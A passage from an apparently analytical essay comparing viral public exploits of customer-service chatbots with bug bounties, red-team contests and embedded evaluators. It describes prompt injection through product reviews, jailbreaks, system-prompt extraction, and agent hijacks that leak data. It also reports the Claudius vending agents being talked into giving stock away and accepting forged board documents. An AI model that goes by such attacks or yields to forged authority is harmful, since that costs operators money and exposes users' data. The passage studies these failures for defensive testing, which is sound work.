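A tenfold improvement may be an overestimate, since the same person tends to run out of new ideas. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied data from 35 bug bounty programs and found that each participant discovers a limited number of flaws, and that programs gain more by bringing in new people with different skills.

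The weakest assumption is that users make their attempts independently, because people copy each other's prompts. The jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected averaged about eleven to a family. Suppose the 100,000 users form groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries the same thing. That leaves 10,000 separate attempts, and the chance that anyone finds the flaw drops from near certainty to 63%. The chance that someone reports it drops only from 39% to 33%, because when a group finds the flaw, any of its ten members might report it.

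People also differ in their chances of finding a flaw, so the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), with one factor for each person. For the forged conversations, *p* is zero for anyone who only types into the chat window, so the company needs a few people who inspect web traffic rather than another million who only type.

A company can estimate some of the risk from flaws that do appear in the chat window without waiting for the public to find them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions a day. They measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refused, then extrapolated from the most dangerous prompts to predict the worst result in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts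 to make predictions about 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

The method depends on the test prompts resembling what the public will type. A developer who has thought only of requests for dangerous chemicals can't use it to predict that someone will ask a car dealer's bot about fluid flow.

### Which failures spread

The calculation used one reporting rate for every flaw, but people are much more likely to post some failures than others. Suppose two flaws are equally easy to find, again with 100,000 users and *p* at 1 in 10,000. If the first is funny and half the people who find it post it, the company has a 99% chance of hearing about it. If the second is dull or hard to recognise and only one in 1,000 of the people who find it report it, the chance is 1%.

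The public is good at finding failures like the DPD poem. One person could produce it in a few minutes, it fitted in a screenshot that was easy to post, and anyone could see without training that a parcel firm's bot shouldn't be insulting the firm.

Public attacks can also find more serious problems when users recognise the harm from their own lives. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) argues that formal audits often miss serious problems that users quickly detect once a system is in use. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) notes that users often discover harmful biases in image generators that expert auditors missed. Someone may notice at once that a picture misrepresents their own group, even if an auditor from outside the group does not.

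Users may not notice data leaks or post about them. A customer who receives a stranger's email address may assume it belongs to the shop. A customer who recognises the leak has a good reason not to post a screenshot, since that would spread it. The exposed OpenAI key never appeared in the conversation.

Indirect injection is hard to notice because the attacker and the victim are different people. A customer who asks about a water bottle and gets a recommendation for a competitor's sees an ordinary, slightly unhelpful answer. The review containing the injected instruction may be on a page the customer never opened, and the person who wrote it won't post a screenshot.

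Public attacks may also miss weaknesses in chatbots that use less common languages. Kaya and colleagues found chatbot websites in 93 languages, but five languages accounted for 81% of the sites, and the other 88, including Uzbek and Bosnian, made up the rest. Earlier research they cite found that models were more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages with little training data. An Uzbek chatbot may therefore be easier to break, but it has fewer users to discover this, and most people on the large social networks couldn't read a screenshot of the exploit.

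Finally, some harms are recognisable only to an expert. In tests by Shen and colleagues, the early version of GPT-3.5, without a jailbreak, answered 5% of questions about illegal activity but 78% of requests for legal opinions, which OpenAI's rules also prohibited. Anyone can see the problem when a chatbot explains how to commit a crime, but a tenant who asks about a tenancy agreement probably lacks the legal training needed to notice that a confident answer is wrong.

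## Whether viral exploits are genuine

A company that hears of a flaw through a viral post first has to find out whether the conversation took place. This was difficult in spring 2026, when posts spread about large companies' support bots writing code for anyone who asked.

### The McDonald's and Chipotle posts

An early post of this kind, about Amazon, was apparently real. On 6 March an X user offered a tip for using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for free through Amazon's customer support. Later that month a similar post showed Pepper, the chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle, answering coding questions. CX Foundation's *Chipotle’s Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) treated this post as fact and reported that Chipotle had since fixed the problem.

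In April the same claim appeared about McDonald's. Posts on LinkedIn and Facebook showed a support bot named Grimace writing a working Python program and then asking whether the user wanted McNuggets or a burger, with the message that people could stop paying for Claude. Cheng writes in *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake* that the original post got thousands of likes and hundreds of shares, mostly from professionals posting under their own names. Cheng, who runs a network for London executives, nearly shared it herself.

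Fast Company then looked into the story. According to Cheng, McDonald's had investigated internally and found no evidence that the exploit happened, and the screenshots and videos were probably fabricated. Debunkings need checking too, since Cheng's article dates the episode to late 2024, more than a year too early.

McDonald's finding of "no evidence" would nearly settle the matter if the company had searched complete logs, but it would mean little if a few employees had just tried the prompt without success. Cheng doesn't say which it was. Still, the story is probably false, because the only evidence for it is a set of images that anyone could have made.

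The Chipotle case is less clear. A spokeswoman told CIO.com that somebody had Photoshopped the viral post, and that Pepper "neither uses gen AI nor has the ability to code" (*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot*, 2026). She did not answer follow-up questions about what Pepper does use or why Chipotle thought the image was fake. The apparent original poster did not reply to CIO.com. Cheng calls the fake "confirmed", but a company's statement about its own product is weak confirmation.

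Then in June, Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reported that Pepper did write code. One developer, Maksim Soltan, worked out how Pepper's chat window communicated with its server. Another, Rob Dezendorf, used this to connect Pepper to a popular open-source coding tool and called the result ChipotlAI Max. *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) quotes the project's page, which said that Pepper could solve programming puzzles and was "still live". Gizmodo wrote that Chipotle quickly changed its product to stop this.

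These accounts contradict each other. Chipotle can't have removed an ability in March that Pepper never had, and if it did remove it then, Pepper shouldn't have been writing code in June. CX Foundation doesn't explain how it knew about the fix. Perhaps somebody tried the bot after seeing the post and got a refusal, but a bot that had never been able to code would also have refused.

The June story also calls for caution. Gizmodo describes no test of its own, and Dezendorf told the site that the project started as a joke and that he had hoped Chipotle would suggest a marketing collaboration. The project's 824 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, show that people liked it but not that they ran it. Chipotle might want strangers' software off its servers even if Pepper had only scripted replies.

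The developers published their code, and anyone who downloaded it before Chipotle's change could have found out in minutes whether it worked, so inventing the exploit would have been risky. Chipotle's bot, Pepper, probably did write code at some point, though the image from March could still be fake. In its denial, Chipotle conflated whether the image was authentic with whether the bot had a weakness.

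### What the news coverage rests on

*McDonald's Chatbot* (Pignati, 2026) still presents the McDonald's story as fact on a page last updated in October 2026, months after the posts. Pignati, who works for the security vendor NeuralTrust, calls the incident "straightforward and repeatable" but names nobody who repeated it. His source is an article on a blogging site for programmers. The page ends by recommending NeuralTrust's product, which filters a chatbot's off-topic replies.

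Pignati groups McDonald's with Chipotle and the Spanish retail chain Alcampo, and concludes that the three cases confirm an industry-wide weakness. One case is probably fake and another is disputed, so those two can't support his conclusion. His advice may well be sound, though, since general-purpose models do answer off-topic questions.

Other coverage is better supported. CIO.com's reporters reproduced the Amazon exploit themselves. In the examples that had spread online, the bot wrote a program that lists Fibonacci numbers or gave a recipe for spaghetti bolognese. Ian Jacobs, an industry analyst, also gave CX Foundation an example of Amazon's assistant still straying off topic in late March. So people can use at least one large company's support bot as a free general-purpose AI, even if every restaurant post was forged.

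Readers could easily overestimate the number of independent checks, though. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column, takes its account of the trend from the CIO.com article published the day before, so the two pieces represent one test.

Nobody in this coverage measured how common the practice is. One expert told CIO.com that an ordinary support question uses 200 to 300 tokens and a coding request over 2,000, and that freeloaders "could" make up 5% of a chatbot's traffic. If 5% of sessions used eight times as many tokens as the rest, they would account for about 30% of all tokens, but the 5% is a supposition. Another expert doubted that many people would bother, because they could use a free ChatGPT account instead.

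### Why a viral post is hard to check

Forging a screenshot takes almost no skill. Any desktop web browser lets a user rewrite the text on a page before capturing it, and image generators can produce the whole picture. Restaurant chains now routinely deal with false stories, according to Restaurant Business' *For restaurants, 'fake news' is becoming a real problem*. In June 2026, for example, images of a supposed one-dollar McDonald's surcharge for drive-through orders spread. Fact Crescendo's *McDonald’s Is Not Testing a $1 Surcharge for Drive-Thru Orders* (2026) found strong evidence that the images were edited or AI-generated, and McDonald's denied the story.

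Longer documents are no more reliable. An anonymous Reddit user who claimed to work for a food delivery company said the company calculated a "desperation score" for its drivers to manipulate their pay. The user then supplied a technical paper full of charts and formulas, with "Confidential" on every page. The paper at first fooled the reporter who wrote Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*. Oddly, although the paper was about software architecture, it also supported every unrelated accusation in the original post.

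A fake screenshot of a chatbot takes even less work than that, and it is harder to disprove because a real chatbot can give different answers to the same request. A journalist who tries the prompt and gets a refusal has learned little. By Fullpath's figures, about 1% of attempts on the Watsonville bot succeeded. At that rate, there is an 82% chance that 20 independent attempts would all fail (0.99²⁰). Someone with the exact prompt would probably do better, but a screenshot often leaves out the earlier messages that made it work.

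A bot may also have changed by the time anyone checks. Chris White's screenshots of the Watsonville bot were genuine, but when The Autopian tried it a day later, it could not get the bot to talk about anything except cars. Without Fullpath's account of what had happened, the screenshots would have looked fake.

The company or its supplier can check the logs, but outsiders usually can't. The company also has an obvious interest in denying a real exploit, which would embarrass it and might encourage imitators. Denials can still be true, however. DoorDash and Uber Eats both denied the story about the desperation score, and PR Daily's *A Reddit hoax went viral. Then DoorDash and Uber Eats fired back* confirms that they were right.

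A company's admission deserves more weight, since a company rarely gains by confirming that its chatbot insulted it. But an admission can be false. For its 20th anniversary, Chipotle posted a dozen strange messages on its own Twitter account and then apologised for "a little problem on the account". A spokesman later told Food Engineering that the episode was a publicity stunt, "far more hoax than hack".

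### What would count as proof

An unedited recording is better evidence than a screenshot if it starts with an empty chat window on the company's own website and includes every message. Earlier messages can change the meaning of a reply. For example, the Watsonville bot said its offer was legally binding, which is much less surprising to anyone who has seen Chris Bakke tell it to say so.

But people can fake recordings too, and the McDonald's posts included videos. With the flawed plugins that Kaya and colleagues found, a recording could also end with a genuine reply that depended on forged messages never shown on screen.

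The evidence is stronger if someone with no connection to the original poster tries the same prompts in new conversations and records how many attempts succeed. One well-documented success shows that an exploit is possible, but even 100 straight failures only make it likely that the success rate is below about 3%, assuming the attempts are independent and the bot hasn't changed.

The company can also use the success rate to judge how urgent the problem is. If a bot writes code for 49 out of 50 people who ask, its instructions barely work. If it does so for one in 500, the company may decide that stricter rules aren't worth annoying real customers. The Amazon exploit is genuine by this standard because CIO.com repeated the exploit, but the article doesn't give a success rate.

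Complete logs can confirm or rule out an exploit if the post says roughly when it happened. They are most convincing when someone outside the company can read them. The Watsonville exploits have this kind of support, since Business Insider saw logs and Fullpath conceded that a small share of the attempts had succeeded. However, the reporters saw only a selection, and logs can have gaps.

The best proof that an exploit is genuine is an effect outside the chat that other people can observe. If the bot issues a refund or changes an account, there is a record in a system that the person with the screenshot doesn't control. For example, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts in 2026, including Sephora's and the Obama White House's, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*.

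Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, says he had trouble believing the story until several sources had verified it. His reaction shows a weakness in one of Cheng's recommended tests, asking what would have to be true for a story to be real. Cheng doubts that McDonald's would have released a bot with such an obvious flaw, but Meta did, with far worse consequences. Plausibility is also a poor sign that a story is true, since Cheng says the McDonald's story spread because it sounded so likely.

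The strongest evidence that an exploit is genuine is an effect outside the chat, but most exploits can't produce one because most bots can only write. The one-dollar Tahoe exploit was genuine even though nobody got the car at that price. The DPD bot's rude poem had no effect outside the chat either, but DPD admitted that the bot had malfunctioned and blamed a system update, which is enough evidence for such a minor claim. The 80% discount supposedly led to a real order, but the only evidence is the shop owner's anonymous post.

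### What a fake is worth

Cheng argues that the McDonald's post still had some merit as a case study, because prompt injection is real even if this example wasn't. Cheng is right about prompt injection. Schneier on Security, for instance, points out that a model may refuse a harmful request in plain text but accept it as a picture made of keyboard characters. A forger who wants to be believed will naturally choose a weakness that many chatbots have.

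For the same reason, the forgery is no evidence about the particular bot. Suppose a manager at a restaurant chain thinks there is a 70% chance that the chain's bot would write code if asked. A forger following a trend would make the same picture whether or not the bot could do it, so a manager who learns that the picture is forged should keep the estimate at 70%.

The forger may also be wrong about how the bot works. If Pepper could only give fixed answers, as Chipotle's denial implied, the company had nothing to fix, no matter how many other chatbots have the weakness.

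Even a fake post can be a useful idea for a test. The manager can open the chat window, ask for a short program, and see within a few minutes whether the bot writes one. A refusal or two wouldn't settle the question, but a few dozen attempts in different words would be much better evidence than the original post. The company could run them before deciding what to tell the press.

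## Bug bounties and organised red-team exercises compared with public exploitation

A restaurant manager who tries a prompt from a viral post is testing the bot after the public has tried to exploit it. Companies can also invite outsiders to look for flaws and decide in advance what will count as proof. They do this mainly through bug bounties, which pay for reports, and organised red-team exercises, which give testers a target and a time limit.

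### How a report moves through a bounty

Suppose a researcher finds that a sentence hidden on a web page can make an AI shopping agent (a model that uses tools to carry out tasks for its user) send the user's address book to a stranger. To report it, she first has to find a programme that covers the flaw. OpenAI has two public bounties, an older one for conventional security holes and one launched in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks. The newer one covers cases where an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent, according to OpenAI (2026), so her finding could qualify. If she picks the wrong programme, staff can move the report to the other.

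The rules also require that any account she uses as a victim be her own test account, as ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports. She can't plant the sentence on a popular website and collect other people's address books.

In the May 2026 rules for its public security bounty, Anthropic asks that each report cover one flaw and include steps its staff can repeat and a working demonstration. It may close reports that are only theoretical or that an AI wrote and nobody checked. For its *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers its AI assistant, Microsoft also asks for the conversation's ID, which users get by typing a short command. Staff can use the ID to look for the conversation, which should make a forged report much easier to catch than a forged screenshot.

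Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the flaw, judging how serious it is and deciding which team owns it. Triage is harder for language models than for most software. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) reports that Google's staff sometimes could not reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They could not tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report was mistaken, or the failure happened only about once in a hundred attempts. A reviewer who tries 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰).

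OpenAI's bug bounty requires that an agent hijack work at least 50% of the time. This keeps triage manageable but excludes some dangerous flaws. If a sentence hidden on a web page gets agents to hand over their users' address books on 30% of visits, and 1,000 users' agents read the page, about 300 people are affected.

Staff also check whether someone else has already reported the flaw. Anthropic pays only for the first report it receives that it can fully reproduce, and it pays once for several flaws with a single cause. It warns that reports about the step where its coding tool asks permission to run a command are likely to count as duplicates because a broader fix is under way. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a flaw that is already public, so a researcher who posts a screenshot before reporting the flaw may lose the reward.

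These rules would disqualify most of what circulates on forums. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreaks, which fell into 131 families of near-copies. A bounty that treated each family as one flaw would have paid for at most 131 of the jailbreaks, or 9%.

If the company accepts the report, it pays the researcher and works on a fix, and the researcher can usually publish afterwards. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no deadline for fixing the flaw, and it asks researchers to stay silent until it confirms in writing that they may publish. Google also wants time to fix the flaw before publication, but Brown and Jaycox say it doesn't try to control what researchers disclose after that.

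A bounty needs enough staff to read the reports it receives, and AI has made reports very easy to write. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its bounty for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) attributes this to a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of them invalid. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a similar flood, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026). Neither programme is mainly about chatbots, but anyone who opens a chatbot bounty to the whole public should expect the same problem.

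### What the companies pay for

OpenAI's safety bounty pays up to $7,500 for a serious flaw that researchers can reproduce consistently, if the report includes clear steps for dealing with it. It runs on Bugcrowd, a company that hosts bounty programs for other organisations, and OpenAI sets the amounts, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

OpenAI pays much more for conventional security flaws than for safety findings. It raised its security rewards in November 2026, and a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000, four times the top safety reward. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that exceptional findings can earn a base of $100,000, plus bonuses for high-quality reports and returning researchers.

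Google set up a separate bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025. The base reward is up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Bonuses for good reports can raise this to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google pays up to $15,000 for attacks that leak sensitive data.

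By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. In the first year of rewards for generative AI, it had paid a little over $50,000 for about 140 reports, and about one in six of them led to a product change. The payments grew quickly but remain a small part of Google's bounty spending. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* puts the 2025 total for all its programmes at over $17 million, shared among more than 700 researchers.

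Google's programme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues", yet its list of paid attacks includes several that a prompt injection could carry out. The distinction apparently depends on the effect. Google treats injected text that makes Gemini give its own user a silly answer as a content problem, but treats text that makes Gemini change a stranger's account as a security flaw.

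Microsoft makes much the same distinction for Copilot. Its rewards run from $250 to $30,000, depending on the type of flaw, its severity and the quality of the report. The highest amounts are for attacks that make a server run an outsider's code. The top reward for manipulating the model's answers is $8,000, and low-severity flaws earn nothing. Microsoft says it typically pays nothing for prompt injections that affect only the attacker, attempts to extract the system prompt, or cases where the model only appears to run code.

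### Bounties for jailbreaks

These companies still pay people to jailbreak their models, but almost only in private programmes and for jailbreaks that are very hard to achieve. They usually ask for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets harmful answers to a wide range of questions.

OpenAI opened such a programme for its model GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and testing ended on 27 July. It offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biological safety questions in a new chat without setting off the moderation system (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). OpenAI invited people from a vetted list and considered applications from others. Testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and everything they found.

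In July, OpenAI made this a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It can also pay smaller rewards for partial success.

Anthropic has also raised its rewards for universal jailbreaks. It first offered up to $15,000 and later up to $25,000, both times for breaking safeguards it had not yet released. Its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed biological information from its most advanced deployed model. Successful applicants get the list of questions and free access to a version of the model for this work.

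This programme has stricter secrecy rules than ordinary bounties. Participants may say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after Anthropic has blocked it. That makes sense for instructions on biological weapons, but it also means that outsiders can't tell how many jailbreaks the testers found or how long each one worked unless Anthropic tells them.

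In July 2026 Anthropic opened another reporting route, this one for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It also released a draft scale that rates the severity of these jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Reviewers score four things: how much the jailbreak gives attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it.

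A jailbreak that is already public gets the maximum score on the scale's last measure, while one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0. Posting a dangerous jailbreak therefore makes it more serious under Anthropic's scale. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new scores 0 overall, no matter how many people have seen it. The scale covers only cyberattacks, but by similar reasoning the DPD poem would also score 0.

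### Why most pranks earn nothing

Probably none of the famous pranks would earn a reward under these rules. OpenAI explicitly excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language, which would rule out the prank that made DPD's bot swear. The one-dollar Tahoe prank affected only the man who typed the request and the dealer. Some users got bots, including Remoteli.io's, to reveal their system prompts, but Microsoft doesn't usually pay for that, and Anthropic says it doesn't try to prevent it, since it publishes its own system prompts.

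A bounty may also not cover products that other companies build with the sponsor's technology. OpenAI's safety bounty covers faults in OpenAI's own products, but the Watsonville bot was Fullpath's product, although it used OpenAI's model. A Microsoft Copilot bounty, part of an invitation-only hacking event in February and March 2026, likewise excluded agents that customers had built badly. A parcel firm or car dealer with its own bot would need to run a bounty itself or have its supplier run one.

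The exclusions can also affect people whom one company refers to another. Microsoft asks people who find a flaw in the OpenAI model behind Copilot to report it to OpenAI, but OpenAI's public safety bounty doesn't cover jailbreaks.

Google has explained more fully than the others why it leaves jailbreaks out. Brown and Jaycox give three reasons. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its harm is hard to determine. The bounty pays only the first reporter, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. Any model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, which Google might never be able to block completely. When Google launched the 2025 programme, it added that a bounty is the wrong format for content problems, because its main purpose is to encourage researchers to report security flaws and abuse directly to Google.

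The argument about harm is convincing for most pranks, but it doesn't cover a bot that posts in public, as Tay did. Duplicates are also a real problem, because prompts with no words in common may exploit the same gap in a model's training, and prompts that look alike may exploit different gaps. If a company paid for each new wording, it would reward people for rephrasing the same exploit.

But the private programmes show that a company can pay for jailbreaks if it narrows the task enough. They define the harm with a fixed set of dangerous questions and require a single technique that gets the model to answer all or most of them, so rewording one request isn't enough. Such a narrow task leaves out nearly everything an ordinary customer would think of trying. In 2024 Google planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to work out how to grade them and recognise duplicates.

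People who find other jailbreaks can still report them, but without payment. Google wants them to use the feedback buttons in its products, Microsoft has a category for "AI derived harm" on its reporting site, and Anthropic gives an email address. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), from December, reports a researcher's complaint that the company doesn't answer such emails and that a jailbreak still works. That is one person's account, but it's easy to see why someone who expects neither money nor a reply would post on X instead.

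A public post also leaves more room for argument about what happened. In June 2026 a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs, an editor at the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the text had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information already available elsewhere. Anthropic was judging its own product. In the private bounty, testers use accounts that Anthropic has linked to the programme, so it should at least be easy to establish which model wrote the text.

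### Support bots that did pay

Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug bounty company Intigriti, described his attacks on companies' AI support agents at the DEF CON conference in 2026. The attacks earned more than $50,000 in bounties in a few weekends, according to *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026). He carried them out without the automated scanning tools that professionals normally use.

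The attacks reached other people's data and accounts, which is what bounties pay for. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire write that most security teams would treat one of the simpler tricks as merely informative. It became serious when combined with a bot that didn't check who was writing to it. Colin Fraser exploited the same kind of weakness when he posed as a manager at the Watsonville dealership, but that bot could only write text, while some of the agents De Ceukelaire tested could look up or change a customer's records.

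The article doesn't give the number of companies, reports or rejected reports, and Intigriti makes its money from bounties, so the total is a poor guide to what another researcher could expect. The article does show that some companies already pay for reports of flaws in support bots. It also suggests that ordinary users could have found few of these flaws by experimenting in the chat window, because De Ceukelaire's work depended on knowing how email and login systems behave, even though the bots accepted plain language.

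### Organised events and contests

Organised exercises bring in people without that kind of expertise and tell them what to try. More than 2,000 people took part in the DEF CON event over three days in August 2023, according to KQED's *Thousands of Hackers Just Tried to Break AI Chatbots at Def Con*. They sat at 156 laptops in 50-minute sessions and chose from 20 challenges on a Jeopardy-style board. Getting a chatbot to make a false claim about a historical political figure earned 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people earned 50.

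Beginners could do well in this format. Ben Bowman, a cybersecurity student who said he had never used AI before, took first place on the leaderboard after getting a chatbot to reveal a credit card number it was supposed to keep secret. KQED's reporter got one chatbot to write a news article about a Great Depression in 1992, but couldn't get any to defame Taylor Swift.

If each person had one session, 2,000 people did about 1,700 hours of testing, or a little over 200 hours for each of the eight chatbots. That's a lot for three days, but nobody could spend a week on one idea, and the points encouraged people to look for failures the organisers had already thought of. The companies knew about the event and would receive the data, so a finding didn't have to go viral to reach them.

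Later contests have been larger or more specialised. In February 2025 Anthropic invited anyone to attack a demonstration of a filter system designed to block questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's page about *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it in about a week, an average of 11 hours each. Four of them, about 1%, got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and they shared $55,000.

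The same spring, the security company Gray Swan ran a contest with the UK's AI Security Institute to test agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 realistic settings. More than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, for example by giving out data or making a forbidden payment. The success rate was about 3%, compared with about 1% in Fullpath's figures for the Watsonville weekend. The two rates measure different things, because contestants wanted prizes for specific violations while the Watsonville crowd wanted anything funny.

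Another advantage of contests over viral exploits is that the organisers keep the failed attempts as well as the successes, whereas failures on social media are mostly lost. A developer can use these records to compare models or see whether a new version resists attacks that worked on the old one.

### How instructions affect what testers find

Organisers have to tell testers what to look for, and their instructions affect the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of which relied on people and 190 on automated attacks. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some called for any kind of bad behaviour from the AI, while others defined one risk in detail.

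The researchers then ran an experiment with AI models in place of human testers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of specificity, which gave 45 sets. An attacking model used each set to produce 100 prompts, software refined the prompts, and the researchers tried them on five target models. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. After the researchers discarded faulty responses, 20,812 of the 22,500 attacks remained.

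Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with broad instructions, 16.1% with intermediate ones and 17.3% with the most specific. When the subject was physical harm, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, perhaps because developers train models to refuse precise requests for something dangerous. The most specific instructions worked best for psychological harm.

Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). They succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. But the success rate was lower when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition may prompt a refusal.

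The findings on examples and definitions are the weakest because there were only five original sets of instructions. Examples were either in every version of a set or in none, so something else about those sets may explain the difference. The effects were also small. The four properties of the instructions together explained about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded, and adding the kind of harm, the original template and the target model raised this to only 10%. Human testers might also react differently from a model; a bored student, for example, can ignore the instructions.

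Success rates don't measure variety, either. In this experiment, instructions that lead to 200 successful versions of one attack look better than instructions that lead to 50 different successful attacks, though the developer would learn more from the 50.

Still, Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms its instructions never asked anyone to look for, and this doesn't depend on the exact percentages. The public has an advantage here, since nobody gave Chris White a list of risks before he asked a car dealer's bot about fluid flow. Public exploitation is also biased, towards whatever is funny, but its biases differ from the organisers'.

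### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began giving a few outsiders far more access than any contest allows. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto the evaluators' reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

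OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These evaluators can examine things that never appear in a chat window and that the public can't reach, including a company's internal use of its models. But a handful of specialists working at two laboratories won't discover that a small shop's bot gives away discounts, and they haven't been asked to look for such flaws. Unlike pranksters, they also depend on the company for access.

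### Twitter's image cropping

Twitter's image-cropping software went through public exploitation, an internal study and then a bounty. It used a model to predict which part of a picture people would look at first, and cropped the preview around that part. In September 2020 users noticed that when a picture contained a white face and a Black face, the preview often showed the white one. In the best-known test, the programmer Tony Arcieri posted tall images with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. Twitter's preview showed McConnell, even when Arcieri swapped their positions.

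The public test of Twitter's image-cropping software was unusually good because anyone with an account could repeat it and the software, unlike a chatbot, would be expected to crop the same picture the same way each time. But a few striking pairs of photographs couldn't show how large the bias was, because people mostly shared the pairs that seemed to show bias. Twitter said it had tested the model for racial and gender bias before releasing it and found none.

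Twitter then tested the model again on a larger set of images. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the company's work on algorithmic ethics, published the results in May 2021 in *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm*. Compared with equal treatment, the model favoured white people over Black people by 4% and women over men by 8%. These biases were much smaller than the viral pictures implied, but users were right about their direction. Twitter began to show full pictures in its mobile apps instead, and Chowdhury wrote that people should decide how to crop an image.

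Later that summer Twitter published the code and held a contest at DEF CON to find further harms in it. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, received $3,500. He altered computer-generated faces step by step and showed that the model tended to favour faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry showed that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic.

Users in 2020 had focused on racial bias, and to some extent on sex bias, which anyone could check with two photographs. The contestants had the code and a reason to look further, so they could test for bias by age, weight and writing system. But Twitter might never have held the contest without the embarrassment of 2020, because its own earlier tests had found no problem. Chowdhury later helped organise the 2023 event at DEF CON, so the public complaint about cropped photographs had some influence on how the industry tests chatbots.

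### The vending machine

The people who tested Anthropic's vending machine behaved like pranksters, but the company had invited them. In late 2025, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs put the machine in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where an AI agent called Claudius ordered stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. Joanna Stern describes what followed in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (December 2025).

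The journalists soon persuaded Claudius to give things away. One convinced it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it eventually made everything free. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish and gave them away. Anthropic then installed a newer version, with a second AI agent to manage it. The journalists forged documents to show that the company's board had suspended the second agent's powers, and both agents accepted this after some discussion. The business ended more than $1,000 in debt.

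Most of this resembles the pranks at Watsonville and the British shop, but Claudius had money to spend, so the journalists found out what happens when a bot can carry out its promises. They also continued for weeks, and Anthropic and Andon Labs could follow all their attempts, including the ones that failed.

It was also cheap, losing a little over $1,000, which is less than a seventh of OpenAI's maximum safety reward, although that figure leaves out the cost of building and supervising the machine. A real shop could do the same by giving a bot a small budget and letting people who don't work on it try to rob it before customers can.

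The journalists, however, weren't representative of the public. They knew the machine was an experiment, expected to write about it, and had colleagues to impress. They had little reason to steal quietly, and Claudius held no private customer records comparable to a bank's or a parcel firm's. A company that wanted to find out whether its system leaks data would have to put test data in it and ask people to try to extract it.

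### The channels compared

The table compares uninvited public exploitation with the four kinds of invited testing. The amounts are the maximum rewards in the programmes described above.

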